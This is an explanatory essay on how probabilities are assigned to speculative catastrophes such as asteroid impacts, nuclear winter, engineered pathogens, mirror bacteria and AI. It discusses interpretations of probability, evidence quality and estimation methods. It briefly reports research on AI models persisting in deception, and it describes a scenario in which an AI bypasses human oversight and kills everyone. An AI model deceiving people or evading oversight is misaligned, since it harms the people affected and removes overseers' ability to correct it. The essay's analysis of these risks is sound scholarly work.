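# Assigning probabilities to speculative catastrophic risks: possibility, plausibility and probability

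## What it means to call a catastrophe possible, plausible or probable

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A global catastrophe is serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, which may or may not lead to extinction. Proposed causes include asteroid impacts, pandemics, climate change, accidents in physics experiments and artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers can count past events for some of these, but for others there are none, and the case for worry rests on argument. People assign probabilities to both kinds, but philosophers and risk analysts disagree about what a probability means when there are no past events to base it on.

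Human extinction caused by AI systems before 2100 would be unprecedented, but nobody can rule it out. People ask for a percentage so often that the answer has a nickname, "p(doom)". Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for a Georgetown University research centre, cites a study in which a worried group and a sceptical group gave figures that differed by a factor of 250. Lohn suspects that part of this disagreement is about what words mean. That seems right, though incomplete. "Could it happen?", "is there a good case that it will?" and "how likely is it?" are different questions, and a single percentage can be read as an answer to any of them.

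### Possible, given what?

To say that something could happen is to say that it is consistent with some set of constraints, and the constraints vary. Boris Kment gives examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012). Nothing can travel faster than light, because a law of nature rules it out. Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. Fred cannot be the killer, because the evidence rules him out.

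The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the epistemology of modality defines a scenario as logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic. Even the Moon vanishing tonight meets this very low standard. A scenario is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature. Human extinction is clearly physically possible, though any particular mechanism for it may not be. A scenario is epistemically possible if nothing that people know rules it out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* gives the example that it might rain tomorrow, given what we know about the weather.

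Kment's version of the last idea is more exact. A claim is epistemically necessary for a person when her evidence, together with ideal reasoning, is enough to rule out its negation. It is epistemically possible for her when her evidence and ideal reasoning are not enough to rule out the claim itself. "Ideal" means free of ordinary cognitive limits, so a scenario that careful thought would exclude does not count as possible, even if nobody has yet done the thinking, though people still call it possible in conversation. Possibility is also relative to a person, so on a dry day rain is possible for someone in a windowless room but not for someone looking out of a window.

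Epistemic possibility depends on what the available evidence leaves open, so something can be epistemically possible even if it is physically impossible. Kment gives the example of gold. On the view that Saul Kripke made famous, gold could not have had any atomic number but 79, yet before chemists did the work, nobody could rule out 78. Similarly, the laws of nature may forbid a proposed mechanism of catastrophe while physicists still lack the evidence to show it. Someone who calls that mechanism "possible" is describing the state of knowledge, and a good enough experiment would make the claim false.

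Epistemic possibility is also an easy standard to meet, because the less a person knows, the more is possible for her. Someone ignorant of epidemiology can rule out fewer pandemics than an epidemiologist can. So when someone says "we cannot rule it out", we can't tell from that alone whether it may be a sign of danger or of how little the speaker knows.

### Frequency, chance and credence

Probabilities are numbers from 0 to 1 that follow a few rules. A certain event has probability 1, and the probability that either of two mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Hardly anyone disputes these rules, but people disagree about what the numbers measure. Alan Hájek surveys the proposed answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*.

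On the simplest frequency interpretation, the probability of an attribute is the share of actual cases that have it within a reference class, the group of cases one has chosen to count. This works very well for actuaries but fails for events that happen once or never. If someone tosses a coin once, the frequency of heads is 0 or 1, whatever the coin's bias, and a coin that nobody tosses has no probability of heads at all. Likewise, the frequency of human extinction is 0 now and would be 1 afterwards, and neither figure is what people want when they ask for a percentage.

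Widening the class creates a different problem, because a single case belongs to many classes. Hájek considers his own probability of living to 80. He is male, a non-smoker, and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and the survival rate presumably differs from class to class. Humanity likewise belongs to the class of mammal species and to the class of technological civilisations, of which we know only one member. Some frequentists appeal instead to the frequency that would emerge if the trial were repeated for ever. An infinite series of tosses of one coin is hard to imagine, and it is even less clear what would count as running the twenty-first century again. Richard von Mises, who developed this version most fully, concluded that the "probability of death" of a single person "has no meaning at all for us", so on his view a request for a p(doom) has no answer.

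Probability can also mean physical chance, often called "propensity": a tendency in a physical situation to produce a given outcome. Karl Popper used this idea to interpret statements such as "the probability that this radium atom decays in 1600 years is 1/2". Such a chance exists whether or not anyone knows about it. There may be a physical chance of extinction by 2100, but David Lewis held that chances strictly between 0 and 1 cannot exist in a deterministic world, so this depends on the physics. Even if the chance exists, nobody has a theory that gives the chance of a particular outcome from eighty years of engineering and politics, as physicists do for radium decay. Donald Gillies objects more generally that claims about the propensity of a single event are untestable, and this objection is strong in the case of extinction.

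Credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability. Bruno de Finetti tied it to betting. Your credence in an event is 0.05 if you would either buy or sell, for 5 pence, a bet that pays £1 if the event occurs. This is awkward for the end of the world, because a winning bet could not be paid. Hájek mentions a man who nonetheless placed such a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999, for a payout of a million pounds. The usual solution is to ask what price a person considers fair, whether or not she would place the bet.

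Someone who gives a probability for a one-off extinction event is reporting a credence, which is her own degree of belief given the evidence she has. It is still a credence if frequencies and physical models inform it, or if she intends it as an estimate of some underlying chance. Writers on the subject often acknowledge this. Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, explains that by the "probability" of a risk he means the "best current subjective estimate" of it. The word "best" implies that some subjective estimates are better than others.

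### What would make a credence right or wrong

A set of credences should at least be coherent, meaning that it obeys the rules of probability. Someone who gives 1 per cent to extinction by pandemic and 2 per cent to extinction by AI, and treats the two as exclusive, should give 3 per cent to "one or the other". If she gives it 2 per cent instead, an opponent can sell her a £100 bet on each for £1 and £2, and buy a £100 bet on "one or the other" from her for £2. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so she loses £1. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and a person is open to one if and only if her credences break the rules of probability.

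Coherence rules out inconsistent probabilities and very little else. As Hájek points out, a person could be almost certain that a particular sentence rules the universe and still be coherent. The worried and the sceptical forecasters can both be coherent too. Some philosophers add a rule called regularity, which requires anything possible to have a probability above zero. If that rule is right, a person who concedes that a catastrophe is possible must give it some positive probability, though even one in a trillion would do.

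Ignorance can't determine the size of a probability either. The principle of indifference assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when no evidence favours one over another. Hájek tests it on a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, asking how probable it is that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less. Spreading probability evenly over side length gives 1/2. But a cube with a side of half a foot has a face of a quarter of a square foot, so spreading probability evenly over face area gives 1/4. Spreading it over volume gives 1/8. "We have no idea, so call it fifty-fifty" fails for the same reason, because it depends on dividing the future into extinction and survival when one could as easily divide it into twenty outcomes.

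Probabilities can also be checked against outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about a tenth of the claims she gives a 10 per cent probability come true. This tests her judgement over many claims. A good record on elections and epidemics is some reason to listen to her about extinction, but only if her calibration carries over to that subject, and the extinction forecast itself provides no evidence that it does.

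A credence is more accurate the closer it is to the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. This standard applies even to a single event. Suppose one person has a credence of 0.25 that humanity will be extinct by 2100, and a sceptic has a credence of 0.001. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to compare their accuracy. If humanity survives, their squared errors will be 0.0625 and 0.000001, so the sceptic will have been more accurate. That doesn't establish that she judged the evidence better, because the other person also thought survival more likely than extinction.

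Lewis proposed the Principal Principle, which links credence to chance. If C is a reasonable person's initial credence and ch is the chance, then C(A | ch(A) = x) = x. That is, supposing that the chance of A is x, and without direct information about whether A happens, she should believe A to degree x. The principle constrains what she should believe about dice, but it gives little guidance about extinction because nobody knows the chance.

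The remaining standard is the evidence. Timothy Williamson holds that evidence supports a hypothesis to some degree regardless of what anyone believes. If so, a credence is right when it matches that degree. Responding to an earlier theory of this sort, Frank Ramsey said that he could not discern such relations and that other people disagreed about them. People who examine the same file in a murder inquiry often do agree on who probably did it, but people assessing speculative catastrophes have so far not converged. This may mean that the evidence supports no precise number, or only that some of them are misreading it.

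### Randomness, ignorance and Knight's distinction

Someone certain that the chance of a disaster is 5 per cent should have a credence of 5 per cent. So should someone who thinks it equally likely that the chance is zero or 10 per cent. But a single research result could change the second person's credence a lot while leaving the first person's unchanged.

Risk analysts call uncertainty aleatory when it comes from randomness in the world and epistemic when it comes from lack of knowledge. Lohn illustrates the difference with a die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Your uncertainty about which side will land uppermost is aleatory, and your uncertainty about what is on the three hidden sides is epistemic. If all three are blank, the chance of rolling a star is 1/6; if all three have stars, it is 4/6. You might say 1/3, based on the sides you have seen,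 but that assumes the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. Looking at the hidden sides would remove the epistemic uncertainty, but the roll would still be random.

Lohn thinks the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance rather than chance. He mentions evidence that AI models persist in deceptive behaviour 85 per cent of the time. That frequency is useful, but it leaves open when a model would begin to deceive and how society would respond. He concludes that probability is often the wrong tool for the subject. The example doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a credence can cover both what is written on a die's hidden face and how the die will fall. The example does show that one number conceals how much of the uncertainty is ignorance and how much is chance, which a decision-maker might want to know before paying for more research.

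Economists have an older distinction that people often confuse with this one. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, proposed using "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for uncertainty that cannot. Following Knight, decision theorists speak of a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are available and "under uncertainty" when they are missing or only partly available. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), Sven Ove Hansson argues that, strictly speaking, the only clear cases of known probabilities are textbook ones, with dice and coins assumed to be fair. Almost every real decision is therefore a decision under uncertainty, and treating one as a decision under risk is a simplification, though sometimes a good one. Engineers with long records of a component's failures may safely treat the failure rate as known, but for a new type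 of component they have only expert estimates, which they must keep revising.

Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty depends on what it means to "have" a probability. *Risk and uncertainty*, a forum post that asks whether the dichotomy is a false one, lists several verbs that people use for this, including "know", "express" and "estimate". Knight's uncertainty disappears if having a probability only means expressing a credence, which anyone can do about anything, and his risk disappears if it means knowing the probability exactly, which almost nobody does. A workable distinction has to be one of degree, according to how much evidence constrains the number. The "risk" in "existential risk" has a looser sense than Knight's, that of an unwanted event that may or may not occur, and many existential risks are uncertainties in his terms.

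### Plausible, and what Bostrom claimed

In everyday use, to call a scenario plausible is to judge that evidence and reasons support it to some extent. Hansson describes toxicologists who have grounds to suspect that a new substance harms people, but whose tests are inconclusive. The harm is more than possible, but nobody can yet give it a probability. Plausibility in this sense comes in degrees but is not itself a probability. In Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical treatment of evidence, Plausibility (capitalized here to mark the technical sense) is one minus the weight of the evidence against a claim. A claim with no evidence for or against it therefore has a Plausibility of 1, though hardly anyone would call it plausible in the everyday sense.

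In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Bostrom claimed that much of the existential risk humanity faces may lie in speculative scenarios to which nobody can assign a rigorous probability, and that a risk is not negligible just because it is difficult to quantify. The second claim is correct, but the difficulty of quantifying a risk is also no reason to assume that it is serious. The first claim is harder to assess, because it compares the sizes of risks that, by hypothesis, nobody can rigorously measure.

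Assigning probabilities to speculative catastrophes raises three questions. The first is where people get the numbers for events without precedent. The second is what people assume when they give a number, and in particular whether someone who agrees to name a percentage has already granted that the scenario deserves to be taken seriously. The third is whether possibility and probability can share a scale, with "cannot be ruled out" near the bottom and "likely" further up, or whether they measure different things.

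## Speculative risks and risks backed by evidence

Bostrom's claim that much existential risk may lie in speculative scenarios depends on which scenarios count as speculative. A risk is speculative if the case for it rests mainly on argument or imagination, with little or no tested evidence for its key steps. It is backed by evidence if past events, measurements or tested mechanisms support those steps. Most proposed catastrophes involve several steps, and the evidence may be much better for some than for others.

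Four questions help to show how speculative a hazard is. Has an event of this kind happened before? Has anybody observed or tested the mechanism that would cause it? Have there been events that resemble it in some respects (partial analogues)? Or is there only a theoretical argument for it? The answers show how much evidence there is about a hazard, including evidence against it. For example, some people have worried that particle accelerators could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. Cosmic ray collisions are a partial analogue, and they are reassuring because they constantly occur at much higher energies without producing such a black hole.

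### From craters to mirror bacteria

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews the evidence for the main candidate risks. Asteroid impact best meets the four tests. An asteroid ten kilometres across made the Chicxulub crater 66 million years ago, and its impact is the leading explanation for a mass extinction. Astronomers have now traced the orbits of 95 per cent of asteroids more than a kilometre wide. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid of that size will hit the Earth in the coming century at 1 in 120,000.

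Supervolcanoes have a record too, but a sparser one. The last eruption that ÓhÉigeartaigh discusses in detail was at Toba, 74,000 years ago. Rougier and colleagues estimate that eruptions on that scale happen once every 60,000 to 6 million years, or a chance per century of between 1 in 600 and 1 in 60,000. So even when everyone agrees that an event has happened, the probability of another can be uncertain by a factor of 100.

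Nuclear winter has never been observed. Two cities have burned after nuclear attacks, but no war has put enough smoke into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The case for nuclear winter rests on a causal chain in which bombs set cities alight, the fires produce soot, and hot air carries some of the soot into the stratosphere, where no rain can wash it out. The soot then blocks sunlight for years, and crops fail. The US National Academies examine this chain in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested, and warn that uncertainty accumulates at every link. They think the uncertainty is greatest for the fires and their emissions, and for the effects on ecosystems and societies.

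The best-known scientific disagreement is about the fires. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two studies, one by Mills and colleagues at universities and a civilian research centre, and the other by Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The groups make different assumptions about the source of the soot and the kind of fire. Mills's group concludes that a regional war would cause a global nuclear winter, while Reisner's group concludes that it would not.

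Robock and colleagues objected that the Los Alamos simulations had too little fuel and too much wind, ended too soon, and left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud, which would lift the smoke higher. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos group ran further simulations with a range of fuel loads and pointed out that its winds of 2.4 metres per second were below the firestorm threshold. It accepted that the effect of the missing heat needed more work, which matters because the height the smoke reaches largely determines the outcome.

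Estimates further down the chain depend on this one. Xia and colleagues calculate that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates extra deaths from skin cancer, using earlier simulations that begin with 5 or 150 million tonnes of soot. These figures assume the soot is there, so even careful calculations of the deaths can't show how likely it is to get there.

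Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly expected severe cooling after a nuclear war, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, attributes this disagreement to institutional interests, since severe cooling would make a nuclear first strike self-defeating. He may be right about the motives, but how high the smoke rises is a physical question that better fire models could settle, regardless of who funds them.

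Both ends of the chain have partial analogues. Past city fires are an analogue for the near end, though the National Academies caution that building materials and cities have changed so much that these fires may be poor guides. The Chicxulub asteroid impact is an analogue for the far end. In the abstract of a Stanford lecture, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), Brian Toon calls the impact's environmental effects physically similar to those of a nuclear war, but more extreme. He also says that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range from none to everyone on Earth.

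Engineered pathogens have better analogues, because natural ones have killed on a vast scale. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population. Koch and colleagues estimate that epidemics after European contact killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas. Leading states have run biological weapons programmes, and the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which wanted to kill almost everybody, tried to weaponise anthrax. But in none of these cases did an engineered pathogen kill a large share of humanity, and people who know the analogues draw very different conclusions from them. Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pathogens in the coming century, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the likelihood of extinction "extremely low", though they do not rule it out. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since existential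 catastrophe is a broader category than extinction.

The evidence that mirror bacteria would be dangerous is almost entirely theoretical. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed or right-handed forms, and a mirror bacterium would be made of the forms opposite to those in all existing life. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making one. They argued that it would probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and so might spread widely and kill. Invasive species are a loose analogue, but the rest of the argument is inference from how immune systems recognise molecules. Biologists understand this much better than they understand how a mirror organism would behave in the wild.

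The scenario in which people lose control of AI also rests mostly on theory. As ÓhÉigeartaigh describes it, developers build a system that plans better than any human but whose goals do not fully match human ones. The system bypasses human oversight and kills everyone as a side effect of something else it does, such as altering the environment on a large scale. Researchers can investigate the early steps, as they do in the work on deceptive behaviour that Lohn mentions, and the evidence about those steps may have changed since the review came out. The later steps, from bypassing oversight to killing everyone, still rest on argument. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent probability to extinction or something equally bad. The survey shows that many people in the field take the argument seriously,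 but this is weaker evidence than a test of the argument would be.

### Evidence for the event and evidence for extinction

Most of the good evidence is about whether an event will happen. Whether the event would kill everyone is a separate question, which the multiplication rule for probabilities makes explicit:

P(extinction from a hazard) = P(the event) × P(extinction, given the event)

Scientists have good evidence for how likely a large asteroid is to hit Earth, but not for how likely an impact is to cause human extinction. Ord thinks an impact by a ten-kilometre asteroid would carry a high risk of extinction and a smaller one a lower risk, while some scholars expect that groups of people would survive even the larger impact. This disagreement makes little practical difference, because if the chance of an impact this century is 1 in 120,000, the chance of extinction from one can be no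 higher. For engineered pathogens, nobody has good evidence for either probability, so there is no comparable upper limit on the risk, and two informed estimates can be as far apart as 1 in 30 and "extremely low".

Several familiar hazards are speculative on the second factor. Scientists once thought that the Toba eruption nearly wiped out humanity, but more recent evidence suggests otherwise, and volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could cause extinction. Natural pandemics are well documented, but ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible path from one of them to extinction. The disease would have to reach nearly everybody and then kill or sterilise nearly everybody it reached. He also thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. All of these hazards are well worth preventing for the deaths they would cause, but someone who cites them as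 evidence-backed extinction risks is relying on evidence that they could kill many people, which does not show that they could cause extinction.

Physics accidents have the opposite profile. An experiment that destroyed the Earth would clearly kill everyone on it, so the dispute is entirely about whether any experiment could do so. Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, puts runaway AI in the same group, as a disaster in which the destruction of life is unavoidable. But a runaway system is one that people have already failed to stop, so the uncertainty moves to the earlier question of how likely people are to fail.

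ÓhÉigeartaigh gives three reasons why robust probabilities are hard to obtain in this field: some events are extremely rare, some developments have no precedent, and some scenarios involve several hazards at once. He thinks many of the hazards could cause a global catastrophe but would probably not cause human extinction on their own, so much of the extinction risk they pose may come from combinations. For instance, a world recovering from nuclear war might not have the resources to divert an asteroid. Even when there is decent evidence about each hazard, there may be none about how societies would cope with both together.

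### Baum on climate change and nuclear winter

Climate change is hard to classify as either a speculative risk or one backed by evidence. Scientists have measured the warming and understand its cause, but they disagree about whether it could cause civilisation to collapse. Beard and colleagues (2021) wrote that nobody had found a "clear and credible mechanism" by which it could cause a global catastrophe, and cited nuclear winter as a risk that has one.

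Baum replies that the case for nuclear winter was never that strong. Beard and colleagues cite a 1983 article by Carl Sagan in a foreign policy magazine. Sagan drew on a one-dimensional model of the atmosphere that predicted cooling of up to 35°C, and later three-dimensional models lowered this estimate to about 10°C. He relied on a private communication with two people for the effect on farming. Researchers have since built proper crop models, mainly for smaller wars, but have barely studied the effects on economies and governments.

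Baum then compares the two risks at similar levels of severity. In extreme cases both have an obvious mechanism. Enough warming would make parts of the world too hot for the human body to tolerate, and enough cooling would bring winter temperatures in summer. People might survive the heat with air conditioning, or the cold with heating and stockpiled food. In moderate cases both risks depend on knock-on effects such as food shortages, epidemics and wars, which nobody can trace with much confidence. Baum concludes that the basis for treating climate change as a global catastrophic risk "is not unusually weak or speculative". He adds that two risks can equally qualify as global catastrophic risks and still differ greatly in size.

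This seems right about the human consequences, where there is little evidence in either case. Climate change has better evidence for the physical event, since thermometers record the warming and nobody has seen smoke from burning cities darken the planet. However, a sceptic who finds the path from moderate warming to collapse too loosely specified could accept Baum's comparison and take nuclear winter less seriously as a catastrophic risk, rather than take climate change more seriously.

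Baum has a second argument, which is that uncertainty itself strengthens the case. He counts an event as a global catastrophic risk if there is some chance that its severity would pass a threshold, such as the death of a given share of humanity. The less certain the severity, the more probability lies beyond the threshold. Suppose that severity follows a normal distribution and that the best estimate is two standard deviations below the threshold. The chance of passing it is then about 2 per cent. If the standard deviation doubles, the threshold is only one standard deviation away and the chance rises to about 16 per cent. (If the best estimate were already above the threshold, more uncertainty would lower the chance.)

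The arithmetic is sound, but Baum draws a rule from it that is harder to accept. He says that a risk should count as a global catastrophic risk until someone shows that it cannot pass the threshold. Under that rule, the less anyone knows about a hazard, the more easily it qualifies, which is also the problem with arguing that "we cannot rule it out". To address part of this problem, Baum also requires a minimum probability of passing the threshold, because some distributions have no upper limit and every event would otherwise qualify. But estimating that probability for a speculative risk requires the evidence that was missing in the first place.

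### Cremer and Kemp on unequal evidence

In *Democratising Risk*, a book chapter they first circulated in 2021, Cremer and Kemp (2024) complain that existential risk studies has no answer to how to compare risks with "different quantities of evidence and degrees of plausibility". They think the field often gives priority to risks such as AI, which data do little to constrain, over risks such as climate change, for which there are far more data. They explain this by arguing that researchers look for a hazard that could kill everybody directly. Speculative hazards more easily seem to fit that description, because a researcher can tell a seemingly complete story about them that nobody can yet rule out.

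What scientists know about heat, crops and geography limits any scenario in which climate change kills everyone, whereas a writer can give a future AI system whatever abilities the plot requires. But having more data about a hazard is different from having more evidence that it causes extinction, and some of the climate data count against extinction. Ord observes, for example, that even with 20°C of warming, some coastal and high-altitude places would stay cool enough for people to survive. Someone who takes all the data seriously could still rank climate change below AI as a cause of extinction, while ranking it above AI as a cause of well-documented suffering that is already under way. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the two extinction estimates as equally firm.

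The estimates follow a suspicious pattern. Well-studied natural hazards get tiny probabilities, and humanity's long survival also limits how high those probabilities can be. The largest figure in Ord's list, 1 in 10 for the coming century, is for AI. New technology may be far more dangerous than asteroids, or estimates may tend to shrink as evidence comes in, with more evidence on the newer hazards still to come. Both could be true, and the figures alone can't show how much of the pattern each explains.

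Cremer and Kemp accept that speculation will always play some part in assessing unseen risks. They suggest a threshold or a "plausibility assessment" to keep attention away from "highly improbable or fictional events". They would also ask how much a hazard adds to the overall likelihood of extinction, and by what plausible pathways, instead of whether it is an existential risk. That is a better question because it covers hazards that do their damage in combination. It doesn't remove the problem of unequal evidence, though, since a speculative hazard's contribution is as hard to estimate as its probability.

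### Problems with the distinction

People use "speculative" either to describe the evidence for a claim or to dismiss the claim. Cremer and Kemp propose a plausibility assessment to screen out improbable and fictional risks, but a risk with poor evidence need not be either. The warning about mirror bacteria is speculative in the first sense, and that alone is no reason to think it false. The warning is still untested, though, even if the people who gave it are serious.

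A hazard can also move from speculative to evidence-backed while the danger itself stays the same. In 1980 Luis Alvarez and colleagues proposed that an asteroid impact had caused the extinction 66 million years ago. Their evidence was a thin layer of rock rich in iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in meteorites. There was no agreed crater until geologists identified Chicxulub about a decade later. The estimated chance of an impact in the near future fell as astronomers plotted the orbits of large asteroids and found that they would miss the Earth. It is therefore a mistake to read "speculative" as "low probability" and "evidence-backed" as "high probability", since better evidence made this hazard more credible but lowered its estimated probability for this century.

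The risk from mirror bacteria may never move from speculative to backed by evidence in the same way. Biologists can test parts of the argument, such as by exposing immune cells to mirror-image molecules. But the decisive test would be to make the organism and see whether it spreads, which the scientists who raised the alarm want to prevent. If people follow their advice, the risk will stay speculative, and later critics will be able to say that nobody ever produced the evidence.

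Every new technology starts without a record, so the lack of one doesn't show whether a technology is dangerous. Before 1945 no nuclear weapon had destroyed a city, and a list of past disasters would have given no hint that one could. ÓhÉigeartaigh suggests that technologies nobody has developed yet may pose the greatest direct risk of extinction, because some of the most destructive technologies are recent and science will probably continue to advance. This may well be true, but it is purely an argument from theory, because nobody can test the mechanism of an invention that does not exist. Once a technology has a design, researchers can at least examine how it would do harm and what it resembles. For most new technologies, that is the only evidence they will have before somebody builds it.

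## Probabilities from past records and causal models

Researchers have published many probabilities for global catastrophes, some based on very little evidence. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) collected 67 of them, covering 13 kinds of hazard, and compared ten methods of producing such estimates. They rated each method informally on four criteria: rigour (how well it uses the limited evidence), uncertainty (how well it handles and reports what is unknown), accessibility (how easily a small research group can apply it) and utility (how much its results help people who make policy or explain risks to others).

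| Method | How it works | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reason from general facts, such as how long humanity has existed | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Project past events forward, or multiply a few simple steps | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Work back from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
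| Bayesian networks | Link causes and effects by conditional probabilities | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | Reuse an existing model, for example of the climate or an epidemic | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Ask one person | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Combine many people's answers | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
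| Weighted surveys | Count some people's answers for more | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | Train experts, or have them compare reasons and revise | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Read a probability off the price of a bet | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The first five methods use general arguments, past events or causal models, and the other five use opinion, although in practice all ten involve some opinion.

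Beard and colleagues mainly complain that poor estimates stay in use when better ones exist. For example, writers on existential risk often cite one estimate of how frequently supervolcanoes erupt, although it is higher than most others and many volcanologists think it too pessimistic. Beard and colleagues attribute much of the bad practice to researchers' concern for their reputations, since admitting uncertainty makes a researcher seem less credible and explaining her reasoning makes her mistakes easier to find. Matters had been worse a few years earlier, when none of the extinction estimates in circulation came from a rigorous method, according to Tonn and Stiefel's *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks* (2013).

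Baum replied to the survey and summarised his reply for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), where he works. He points out that the probability of a catastrophe depends on how severe an event must be to count as one. Beard and colleagues set the minimum at the collapse of civilisation, while others set it at extinction. Two researchers who agree about the likelihood and effects of a nuclear war could therefore publish very different probabilities of "existential catastrophe".

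Baum also noticed that the methods with the best results are generally the hardest to use. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accept this in their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment*, but maintain that the field could easily become both more rigorous and more accessible. They are probably right, because writing down one's assumptions takes very little effort.

### No event in n trials

The simplest way to estimate the probability of something that has never happened is to count the times it could have happened. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for doing this assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance p of producing the event, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely before the first trial. After n trials and s events, the probability of an event at the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2), or 1/(n + 2) if there have been no events.

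The result comes from averaging over the possible values of p. If the chance is p, the probability of n trials without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ, so high values of p lose weight as quiet trials accumulate. The weighted average is

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

Suppose that at the start of 2026 someone wants to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction that year. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and counting all of them gives her about 1 in 200,000. If she starts in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, she has 70 years without extinction and gets 1 in 72. If she starts in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, she has three years and gets 1 in 5. All three calculations use the same fact, that humanity has not gone extinct, but the highest answer is 40,000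 times the lowest.

The longest record is the wrong one to use, because AI could not have killed anyone before it existed, but the shortest has almost no data. With no trials, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/2, so after three trials the answer still mostly reflects the assumption that every value of p was equally likely. Some statisticians prefer Harold Jeffreys's starting assumption, which gives 1/(2n + 2), roughly half of Laplace's answer for long records.

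The choice of unit also matters. Suppose a technology has existed for ten years without a disaster, and we want the probability of a disaster in the next ten. If a trial is a decade, there has been one trial without a disaster, and the probability is 1/3. If a trial is a year, the probability of at least one disaster in the next k years, after n years without one, is k/(n + k + 1), which here is 10/21, or 48 per cent. This is the cube factory problem again, since treating all yearly chances as equally likely is not the same as treating all ten-year chances as equally likely. The difference is very small when the record is long.

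The estimate also depends on the choice of reference class. A sceptic might put AI in the class of major inventions. If there have been 100 of those and none has caused human extinction, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1 in 102 for the next one. A worried person might choose the class of encounters between one kind of human and a more capable kind, with people now as the less capable party. That class includes extinctions, since our own lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction. If two of four such encounters had ended that way, the rule would give 1 in 2. Choosing between the classes requires deciding whether advanced AI is more like a steam engine or a rival species, which is most of what the two people disagree about.

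Some arguments estimate the risk of extinction from humanity's age alone. In 1993 Richard Gott reasoned that if our position in human history is random, there is a 2.5 per cent chance that we live in its last 2.5 per cent. Humanity's past would then be at least 39 times as long as its future, so after 200,000 years there is a 2.5 per cent chance that it has less than about 5,100 years left. Laplace's rule, applied year by year, gives almost exactly the same result. Other versions of this "doomsday argument" count people born instead of years. Beard and colleagues found one published figure as high as a 20 per cent chance of extinction within a century, whereas Gott's reasoning gives about 1 in 2,000. They think such arguments may be useful as starting points to which a researcher adds evidence. But when little evidence is available, the starting point largely determines the answer.

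### Extrapolating from smaller events and near misses

When only small disasters have occurred, researchers can estimate how quickly frequency falls as severity rises. Millett and Snyder-Beattie did this for deaths from biological attacks. They assumed a power law, under which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by a constant factor. For example, if attacks that kill at least 1,000 people happen once a decade and that factor is ten, attacks that kill at least a billion would happen once in 10 million years. If the factor is about three (the square root of ten), they would happen once in 10,000 years. All the evidence comes from small attacks, so the researcher has to assume that the same curve continues for another six orders of magnitude.

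Near misses can add information about rare events. If an asteroid of a certain size hits the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year, a century of records has a 67 per cent chance of containing no impact. The observed frequency would then be zero, and Laplace's rule would give about 0.01, more than twice the true value. Gordon Woo suggests also counting the asteroids that passed close by. This works well for asteroids, because astronomers can calculate how often a close pass would have been a hit. Researchers have tried the same approach with nuclear crises, but they have to judge how near each miss was, because nobody can calculate how often a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis would have ended in war.

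### What humanity's survival shows about natural risks

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the record of survival to set a limit on the risk instead of a best guess. They assume that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is a constant, m. The probability of surviving for T years is then

P(surviving T years) = exp(−mT).

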